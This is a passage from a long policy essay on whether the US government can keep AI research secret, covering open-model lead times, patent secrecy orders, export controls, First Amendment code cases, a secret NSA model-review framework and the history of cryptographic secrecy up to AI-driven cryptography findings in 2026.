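A lead helps less if repairs take longer. With a repair time of five years, a three-month lead would reduce total exposure by only about 10 per cent and a twelve-month lead by 36 per cent. Some dangers might take that long to repair, such as a weapon against which people need a new vaccine and the factories to make it. Real repairs also slow down towards the end, and some owners never finish. Those owners stay exposed because a released model remains available.

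The example also depends on the state telling the owners about the flaws, because a three-month lead protects nobody if officials keep the discovery to themselves for all three months. Anthropic used its lead for defence in April, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations to help them secure their software. A project as compartmentalized as General Groves's would find it difficult to share a model this way. Its intelligence officers might also prefer to leave the flaws unrepaired and exploit them.

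The lag of open models is also not always the right measure, because a closed developer can catch up sooner. OpenAI had a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview within weeks. A foreign government might also catch up early but keep it secret, which would leave defenders less time than the public record suggested.

### Should the state publish models itself?

The House chairs want the government to support an American alternative, and an American open-weight initiative is among the twelve recommendations described in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Smalley also quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who sees a risk if the United States does not compete seriously for users of cheap open models. In September, a bill to promote American open models advanced in Congress, according to *Congress advances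 new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

The best reason for this policy is that businesses will use cheap open models whatever a state project does, and Washington would rather those models came from a developer that American courts can reach. Public money could also pay for publishing the training data and code, as the Swiss consortium did and companies rarely do. Outside researchers could then check how the model came to behave as it does.

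Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, takes the opposite view. After Kimi K3's launch, he wrote that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopia. OpenAI earns its money by selling access to closed models, so it has an interest in the question. But a developer must still pay for the next training run, and free copies of its last model make that harder.

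The chairs' proposal would let the government release models good enough for customer service and programming while keeping its most capable model secret. That would weaken the commercial case for Chinese models without giving up the lead. It would still carry risks, because the government could not take a released model back, and a model trained on the secret one's outputs would reveal something about its capabilities.

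### What would settle the argument

On present evidence, open weights make it nearly pointless to hide abilities that businesses already use every day. Keeping a new and dangerous ability secret is still useful if defenders can make real use of the delay. Aschenbrenner disagrees with people such as Narayanan and Kapoor mostly about how many abilities are of this second kind and how long the delay would last.

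Testers could measure the lag better by choosing a few dangerous tasks in advance, keeping the problems private, and recording how long open models take to match a capability that its developer has never sold. If open models caught up as fast as they do with public products, distillation would matter less than the House chairs believe, and a state project could expect only a short lead. If they took a year or more, the lags measured so far would understate how long secrecy can preserve a lead.

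The organisations that received Mythos Preview early could supply the other missing figure, how long their repairs took. If most fixed the serious flaws within three months, even the current lag of open models would give defenders enough time. If repairs took years, a state would need a much longer lead than it could count on today.

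## What legal powers could the US government use to make AI research secret?

A state project can protect a lead of a few months only if officials have the legal power to stop the research from spreading. No single American law gives them that power over AI, so they would have to combine rules on contracts, patents and exports, most of which Congress and earlier presidents wrote for other technologies. In 2026 officials have also relied on requests that companies were formally free to refuse.

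### Contracts and clearances

Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so the government usually brings a company's work under the order by paying for it. The agency's contract includes a specification of which information to classify and at what level. The company needs a facility clearance and must show that foreign owners cannot influence the classified work to get one. Every employee who will see the classified material needs a personal clearance, which normally requires US citizenship.

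Cleared employees also sign a nondisclosure agreement that still binds them after they leave, and courts enforce such promises strictly. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take everything he had earned from it. A state project could therefore silence its own staff far more easily than the government could silence *The Progressive*, whose writer had made no such promise.

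A contract covers only the work done under it, so the company keeps what it discovered earlier and what it discovers on its own commercial models. A researcher who does both contract and commercial work may not know which one produced an idea. A company can also turn the contract down. The Defense Production Act authorizes priority ratings such as "DX", and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. Neither power turns a company's own research into classified information.

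### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies even to inventions the government didn't fund. The Patent Office shows applications on sensitive subjects to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors who comply may claim compensation.

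The Federation of American Scientists counted 6,057 secrecy orders in force in 2022. Many cover government-funded inventions. Those that bind private inventors with no government support are called "John Doe" orders. Reviewers have looked well beyond weapons. For example, a 1971 list of subjects for them to check included solar cells more than 20 per cent efficient.

The Invention Secrecy Act leaves a gap for AI because it applies only when somebody applies for a patent. Patent applicants must disclose how their invention works in return for a temporary monopoly, so a company that wants to keep its training method secret has little reason to apply. Courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. Even when a company does apply, officials may have little time to act before the research is published. Google filed its first patent application on the transformer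 in May 2017, about three weeks before its researchers posted the paper. To stop the paper, an official would have had to recognize the design's importance within those weeks, when hardly anyone in the field did.

### Export controls

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods, regardless of who funded the research. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before controlled technology leaves the country. Explaining the technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export (a "deemed export"), unless that person is a permanent resident or has asylum. A strict control on training methods would therefore prevent many American research teams from sharing those methods with some of their own members without a licence.

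But the rules exempt published information, meaning information that anyone may obtain and pass on freely. Posting a training method online therefore does not count as exporting it, even if engineers in Beijing read it. The rules also exempt fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish and intend to publish.

The second exemption follows a policy that President Ronald Reagan set in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive states that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Under the directive, if national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, agencies should classify it instead of imposing a lesser restriction. Later administrations have reaffirmed the policy, although any president could revoke it.

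The directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves. When OpenAI and Google stopped publishing their best methods, those methods lost both exemptions, which has made it easier for the government to impose secrecy on them. A university group that publishes everything has much stronger protection against government secrecy than a company that hides its training method.

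In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time. The rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models no more powerful than the best open one, since controlling those would have achieved nothing. It did not cover training methods. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told staff not to enforce it.

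Thirteen months later the same administration used export controls far more aggressively. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Chen (2026) in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on general sale (Tech Policy Press, *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*).

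A senior official blamed the export control order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to weaknesses in Fable 5, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that it did not specify any national security concern. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) also quotes the company as accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

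The legal basis for the directive to Anthropic looks contestable. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) traces it to the 2018 Act and to the department's practice of telling a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular item. Such a letter takes effect without a published rule. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review reports that the letter to Anthropic cited a provision allowing interim controls on emerging technology and an unexplained concern about military intelligence uses. According to the essay, Anthropic could plausibly have invoked the exemption for published software. It seems doubtful that the software counts as published, because customers never received the weights and could not pass them on.

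The order also raises a question, because it isn't clear what Anthropic had exported if only the model's answers crossed the border.

No court has had to decide the question. Anthropic complied within hours, and the 2018 Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency, which leaves a company mainly with constitutional claims. The restriction seems to have eased by 1 September, when the company released Fable 5.1. The episode showed how quickly officials can cut off access to a product. The order did not make Anthropic's methods secret from Americans, but it covered the company's foreign employees and so had some effect inside the laboratory.

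### Computer code as speech

A control on publishing AI research would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. The two most relevant cases concern encryption software, which US export rules treated as a weapon until the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he would need a licence, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another, so the licensing system was a prior restraint on speech. They found it unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and allowed no proper review by a court. The court then withdrew the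 opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the ruling is not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the internet for his course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him because code mostly performs functions and only occasionally expresses ideas. In April 2000 another appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The ruling still stands, but the judges also said that the government may take account of what code does when it runs, and that national security could justify some restrictions. They sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

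A research paper on a training method has the strongest protection, since it is ordinary scientific writing. Training code comes next, because other engineers read it to learn how the method works. Weights have a much weaker claim, because no one can read them for their meaning and people download them almost entirely to run the model. A court could reasonably decide that a limit on sharing weights regulates a machine, although researchers who study how models work internally would reply that the weights are what they study. The government therefore probably has more legal room to restrict weights than to restrict papers.

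### A voluntary framework that the public cannot read

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary testing scheme and disclaimed mandatory licensing. But the disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls without formally contradicting the executive order.

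The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join. It also warns that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal computer systems would create a target for attackers. A state project would face the same danger on a larger scale.

The White House announced in early August that its AI framework was finished but refused to disclose it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Later that month, the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) said it wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official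 says*). The NSA's director helps to set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake, and proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres that already hold clearances.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes its complaint about a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The two sides agreed in September on which records the government would look for, but officials then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

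Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index that the government produced on 30 October. The index lists 30 records, 60 pages in all, and the government withheld every page. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the scheme. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release.

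Officials withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, which seems inconsistent with Constantin's report that it was unclassified. They may have classified it in the meantime. Executive Order 13526 allows that even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official takes part in the decision.

The 28 messages show how a voluntary scheme can expand what the government may classify. A company owns its customer list, but when it sends the list to the government and an official writes back to approve some of the names, the reply is a government document. The government has withheld these replies on national security grounds. The same could happen with test results, because the NSA's assessment of what a model can do belongs to the NSA even when a private developer owns the model.

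The review may also not be fully voluntary, despite its name. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei does not name the models or say what law officials relied on. A government can effectively reject a model under a voluntary scheme only if the developer fears the consequences of releasing it anyway, and after June every developer knew that the Commerce Department could act in an afternoon.

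*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the government's review of AI model releases a de facto licensing system. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026, for Protect Democracy) says the review has no legal authority at all. That is probably too strong, since officials can fall back on export controls, but no statute sets up the review or gives developers a way to appeal. Geo News reported that the NSA is considering whether to require clearances for some private research on cryptography, and it is unclear what law would support that either.

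Nuclear officials relied on voluntary compliance for thirty years before the *Progressive* case. An informal request works well with a few large companies that want the government's goodwill, but it is little use with a university researcher who has already posted a paper.

### Marc Andreessen's account

In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, said Biden administration officials had told him at a meeting that May not to bother funding such companies, because a few large firms would dominate the field under close government control. By his account, when he objected that universities everywhere taught the mathematics behind AI, the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the Cold War and could do the same to this mathematics.

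Andreessen did not name the officials. He had also backed Trump in the election and had money at stake in the argument. The remark was at odds with the administration's published policy, since an agency of the Commerce Department advised against immediate restrictions on open-weight models in July 2024. An official could still have made the remark, because officials can speculate in meetings about policies the administration never adopts.

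The history in the remark is exaggerated. Physicists kept publishing about the nucleus under the Atomic Energy Act, and officials released a great deal of reactor science in the 1950s. The legal threat was also weaker than it sounded, since officials in 2024 would have needed a new law to classify mathematics that private researchers had worked out on their own.

### A born-secret law for AI

If Congress passed a born-secret law for AI, making certain methods secret from the moment anyone thought of them, its first difficulty would be defining those methods. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could refer to atomic weapons and fissile material, which are physical things that an inspector can recognise. A training method can't be identified this way, and each plausible definition has problems.

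| Possible definition | What it would cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "All data concerning" the training of frontier models | Almost the entire field | It would take in textbooks, chip manuals and years of published papers |
| Methods used in training runs above a set size | The methods of a few large developers | Researchers usually find a method in small experiments first |
| Methods that cut the computing power needed by a set factor | Valuable algorithmic insights | Nobody knows the factor until someone has tested the method |
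| A list of named techniques | What officials already know about | A public list shows rivals where to look, and a secret one gives no fair warning |
| Whatever staff of licensed developers learn at work | People with access to the largest computers | Everyone else may publish the same idea |

The third definition comes closest to what a government would want to protect. Let C₀ be the computing power needed to reach a certain loss with published methods, and C₁ the amount needed with the new one. The gain is

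g = C₀ / C₁

and the statute might make any method with a gain of 2 or more secret. Now suppose that three researchers separately find improvements with a gain of 1.3 each. All three may publish. If the improvements work independently, someone who reads the papers and combines them gets

1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

and has created a secret out of public material, much as the government said Howard Morland had done. The gain can also change with scale. A method that saves little in a small model may save a great deal in a large one, so a student could break the law without any means of finding out.

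Congress would do better to combine the second and last definitions. The law would then cover, for a fixed period, information that licensed developers produce in connection with very large training runs and that an official has identified in writing. Such a law would be much easier to obey. It would also no longer be a born-secret law, because the secrecy would begin with the official's decision.

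A born-secret law would give the government a stronger position in court than it had in the Pentagon Papers case, when it had no specific statute to rely on. Judges also tend to defer to Congress on national security. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made it a crime to give even peaceful legal training to designated terrorist groups, and in January 2025 it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. But the terrorism law covered only speech coordinated with those groups, so people could still say the same things independently. The Court treated the TikTok law as a rule about foreign control of an app, not as an attempt to suppress particular ideas. A born-secret law would forbid independent researchers to publish their own ideas because of their content, and courts examine that kind of restriction most strictly.

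The evidence on how AI knowledge spreads would then matter. When the Supreme Court struck down an order against press coverage of a murder case in 1976, it asked whether the order would have prevented the harm. A researcher charged under an AI statute could point to open-weight models, Chinese papers and the few months that rivals usually need to catch up. The government would have to show that the method was still unknown abroad and that a short delay justified the restraint. It might be able to show this for a method behind a new and dangerous ability, but it would be very unlikely to succeed for AI methods as a class.

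The judges in Bernstein's case also objected to the licensing procedure. Congress could meet that objection by setting short deadlines, providing prompt court review and requiring the government to prove its case. But that process would take much longer than posting a paper, which a researcher can do in a minute.

A secrecy law limited to licensed developers and their staff would probably survive in court, since people who accept access to a sensitive project can agree to keep quiet about it. The same law would probably fail if applied to outsiders, unless the government could prove a grave and specific danger. Even the narrower law could be expensive for the government, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets are a form of property. A company that Congress barred from using its own methods could therefore argue that the Fifth Amendment entitles it to compensation.

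## Can governments keep code-breaking mathematics secret?

Cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes, is the closest test of whether a government can control abstract research by private people. A code-breaking method needs no uranium and may fit in a few pages, and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to hide one. Since the 1970s, governments have tried to keep such methods secret. In 2026 the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried again with three AI companies.

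### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, showed in a classified paper that this was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key secret for unlocking them. Ellis could not find a practical way to do this.

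Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in an evening in late 1973. He did it in his head, because he wasn't allowed to write down secret work at home. A computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but takes an impractically long time to recover them from the product, at least by any published method. In the modern form of the scheme, the receiver picks two primes, p and q, and publishes their product n and another number e. The sender turns a message m, written as a number, into

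c = m^e mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The receiver gets the message back with

m = c^d mod n

The receiver chooses d so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Finding d is easy for someone who knows the primes. With p = 5 and q = 11, n is 55, and e = 3 and d = 27 work. The message 2 is encrypted as 2³ = 8, and dividing 8²⁷ by 55 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. In practice n has more than 600 digits.

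Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson then found a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ kept all three results secret. American academics, who seem to have had no hint of the British work, reached the same results within seven years.

| Result | Found in secret | Found openly | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, published November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
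| Encryption using two primes (RSA) | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | about 16 years |

Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, was also getting close. In the autumn of 1974 he proposed a way of agreeing on keys in public as a class project, but his teacher was unimpressed. GCHQ admitted that it had discovered the methods first only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then the rediscovered methods protected much of internet commerce, and for twenty years the agency had been keeping little more secret than the fact that it had found them first.

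Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer. It is a way of attacking ciphers by tracking how small differences between messages change the coded results. IBM researchers found it while designing a cipher for the US government, strengthened the cipher against it and, after talking to the NSA, told nobody why. This is the better precedent for 2026 because the secret was a method of attack and a company kept it at the agency's request. But hardly anyone outside government studied ciphers in 1974, and a similar secret seems unlikely to last sixteen years now.

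### The NSA and the academics

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society about to hold a symposium that included papers on cryptography. He warned that publishing such work without a licence could break the arms export rules. Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but reporters soon found out. The agency denied being behind the letter, and Senate investigators accepted the denial. Stanford's lawyers advised Martin Hellman to present his students' papers himself at the symposium that October, because the university could more easily defend a professor. He did so, and the papers were published despite Meyer's warning.

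In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. The public learned of this only in 1980, through congressional hearings.

Secrecy orders on patents had firmer legal support. In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and another on Carl Nicolai, who had invented a cheap voice scrambler for citizens' band radio with three partners in Seattle. Both objected publicly. Davida's chancellor took up his case, and officials lifted his order in June. Nicolai, who had no university to support him, had to wait until October for officials to lift his.

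Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then made an unusual appeal to the public. In a 1978 interview with *Science*, he suggested that the agency might need authority over cryptography like the Department of Energy's authority over atomic research, which would have made cryptography born secret. In a January 1979 speech, he warned that unrestrained public discussion of cryptography would seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence from communications.

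Congress did not give him the power, so he settled for cooperation. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group with the NSA's encouragement. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint would harm the research. The scheme seems to have faded during the 1980s as researchers stopped using it.

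Two later episodes show why the agency had so little control. In January 1987 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a method of proving one's identity that three Israeli researchers had invented in Israel and already presented at conferences. Officials withdrew the order within weeks. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle, who by then worked there, and Xerox agreed. But reviewers already had the paper, and one of them gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet. As in the *Progressive* case, one person with a copy and somewhere to publish it was enough to defeat the attempt at secrecy.

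### The export rules of the 1990s

By the 1990s the theory was public, and the government turned to controlling products. American companies could generally export encryption software only if it used keys of no more than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, searched through them in eight days using idle computers at his institute and elsewhere. When Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad, prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters published the program's source code as a printed book, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

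The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary software. But in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the controls were also costing American companies sales. The government largely dropped the controls in January 2000, while Bernstein's lawsuit was still in progress.

### What the companies found in 2026

RSA and the newer elliptic-curve cryptography still protect most connections on the internet. A large quantum computer could break both, so in 2024 the US standards agency NIST approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different mathematical problems. Most organisations expected to have years to switch.

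Then AI models became good at mathematics. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption, in private talks that began in the summer of 2026. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei names no sources for this. In early October OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results, and a security expert at Johns Hopkins University warned that "we might lose public key cryptography", according to *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (Roberts, 2026).

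In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly reported these to the government. They did not name the systems affected or indicate whether both companies had found the same flaws.

The evidence for the research pauses is weaker. Anthropic has been in a "holding pattern" on AI-powered cryptography since October, according to one of two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News. Google nearly halted its own work in November, according to the same report. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*.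 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* attributes this instruction to a fear that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

Reuters's sources said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. The New York Times had already reported the same about OpenAI and Anthropic, also citing unnamed people. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with the agency. That would resemble General Groves's compartmentalization, applied inside private companies and apparently without a contract. VandeHei is less sure that everyone complied. Neither the NSA nor any of the companies has confirmed the request, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

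### A warning that leaves out the details

On 2 December, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office warned the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. They said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call.

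The agency did not name the weakened systems, but outsiders could soon narrow them down. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that people should assume the warning concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Tsai also quotes a report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti, who was surprised by the warning and called it quite rare.

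The partial secrecy caused confusion. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advice to those papers. This was an easy mistake to make when officials would not explain what had prompted the advice. A real link would have been a reason to hesitate before adopting the new standards. The companies had to explain on 5 December that the undisclosed weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards. Meanwhile, the price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed official saying that people didn't need to hoard food.

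The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on common cryptography. These safeguards could also affect a university cryptographer who doesn't work for the companies and has signed no agreement with them, but relies on a commercial model that may no longer help with part of the job.

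On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering stricter controls. These might require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, limit what customers can do with commercial models, and let the agency see significant code-breaking results first. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Reuters could not tell whether the controls would become formal rules, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Everything known about the proposals comes from the same two unnamed sources.

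### How quickly AI-made results converge

The time between the two companies' cryptographic discoveries would be a good measure of how long such a secret can last. The companies are withholding the dates, so the best substitute is another result from the same autumn.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n variables, each either true or false, can be set so that they satisfy a list of conditions with up to three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods existed, but the hypothesis held that even the best of them would need about

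2^(c × n)

steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Most theorists believed this, and many other results depended on it.

On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model working without human input found the core of an algorithm that breaks this limit, as Anthropic described in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). On 26 October, OpenAI released its own refutation, with a computer-checked proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. None of this broke a cipher in use, since mathematicians could already factor large numbers in less than exponential time.

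If the government had classified Anthropic's algorithm on the day the model found it, but had done nothing about OpenAI, the secret would have lasted ten days. Cocks's secret lasted more than three years. This comparison exaggerates how much faster rediscovery has become, because everyone in the field knew about 3-SAT, whereas few people in 1973 had thought of the problem Cocks solved. Near-simultaneous discoveries also attract attention, and nobody has counted the AI-made results that only one company has found. Still, there are good reasons to expect more such discoveries. The leading companies train similar models on much the same mathematical literature, each can set thousands of copies to work on one question, and breaking RSA is at least as obvious a target as 3-SAT.

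However, both companies are American. A government with authority over them could have kept the algorithm from the public for longer than ten days, and the three pauses suggest that the NSA can already get a similar delay by asking. For national security, the important question is how soon a foreign laboratory would find the same algorithm. The lags measured on general benchmarks and hacking tasks, about three to seven months, are probably a better guide to that than ten days. The real lag could be shorter if a Chinese company has a strong mathematical model that it hasn't released, or longer if breaking a cipher takes more computing power than any Chinese company can spare.

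### Time to replace the weak systems

The case for secrecy depends on what defenders do with the time. The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple test for planning against quantum computers, and it works just as well here. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the time its sender needs to replace the weak system, and z the time until an adversary can break that system. Some messages will be exposed if

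x + y > z

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner, so for them y is about seven months at most. A login code is worthless after a few minutes, which makes x close to zero, so keeping the mathematics secret until that summer would protect it. Otto reports that federal agencies have until 2030 and that Google is aiming for 2029. For an agency that needs the full four years and sends messages that must stay secret for twenty-five, z would have to be at least 29 years, which is longer than any pause will last. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and replacing the encryption won't protect the messages they have already stored.

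Secrecy about the method is therefore most useful for protecting things that need to be secure only when they are used, such as logins, payments and the digital signatures that show a software update is genuine. This is still very valuable, because a forged update could let an attacker into millions of machines, and keeping the method secret for a few months would give the largest companies time to prevent that.

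Pausing research goes further than keeping results secret, so it needs its own justification. VandeHei reports a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A state that doubted the companies' security would have good reason to prefer that nobody complete an attack that could be stolen. This argument is stronger for mathematics than for most AI research, because a complete attack, like a model's weights, might be a file that a thief with enough chips could use at once.

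Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government should decide who sees such work and when. He treated encryption as something of a special case, so he was not conceding the same power over the rest of AI research. Altman runs a company that needs the government's goodwill, but the principle is reasonable, because a private firm that can read the world's bank traffic should not decide alone what to do with that ability.

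It is less obvious that the NSA should decide for the government. With a first look, the agency would learn of weaknesses it might rather exploit than report, and it has handled that conflict badly before. For more than five years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret in order to exploit it. Unknown hackers obtained the agency's attack tool and published it in April 2017. A month later criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. To its credit, the agency did warn the public in 2026, sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei, but that warning was voluntary and doesn't guarantee that the agency will disclose the next discovery.

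### "No monopoly over math"

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Taken literally, this is too strong, since GCHQ had a monopoly on RSA for more than three years, and IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis from the public for about sixteen. But both secrets ended when others independently rediscovered the methods, as Soghoian would expect, and neither was kept during a race between companies with thousands of AI agents.

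The warning also makes rediscovery easier. GCHQ could keep silent because nobody outside needed to act on what it knew. In 2026 the government had to persuade millions of organisations to replace their cryptography, which required revealing that the weaknesses existed. A foreign laboratory now knows that a 2026 AI model could find them and roughly which systems they affect. Hiroshima helped Soviet physicists in the same way, as o1-preview helped DeepSeek. A vague warning protects the method a little longer but is easier to ignore.

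Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped found modern cryptography, supports some of the secrecy. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomes coordination with national security agencies and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but she objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so if American researchers stop trying, the public learns less about which systems are safe while adversaries keep trying. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in public confidence in cryptography, but cryptographers have made this argument for decades. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article approvingly in their joint statement, which suggests that they did not stop the research willingly and that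 they disagree with the NSA about the pause.

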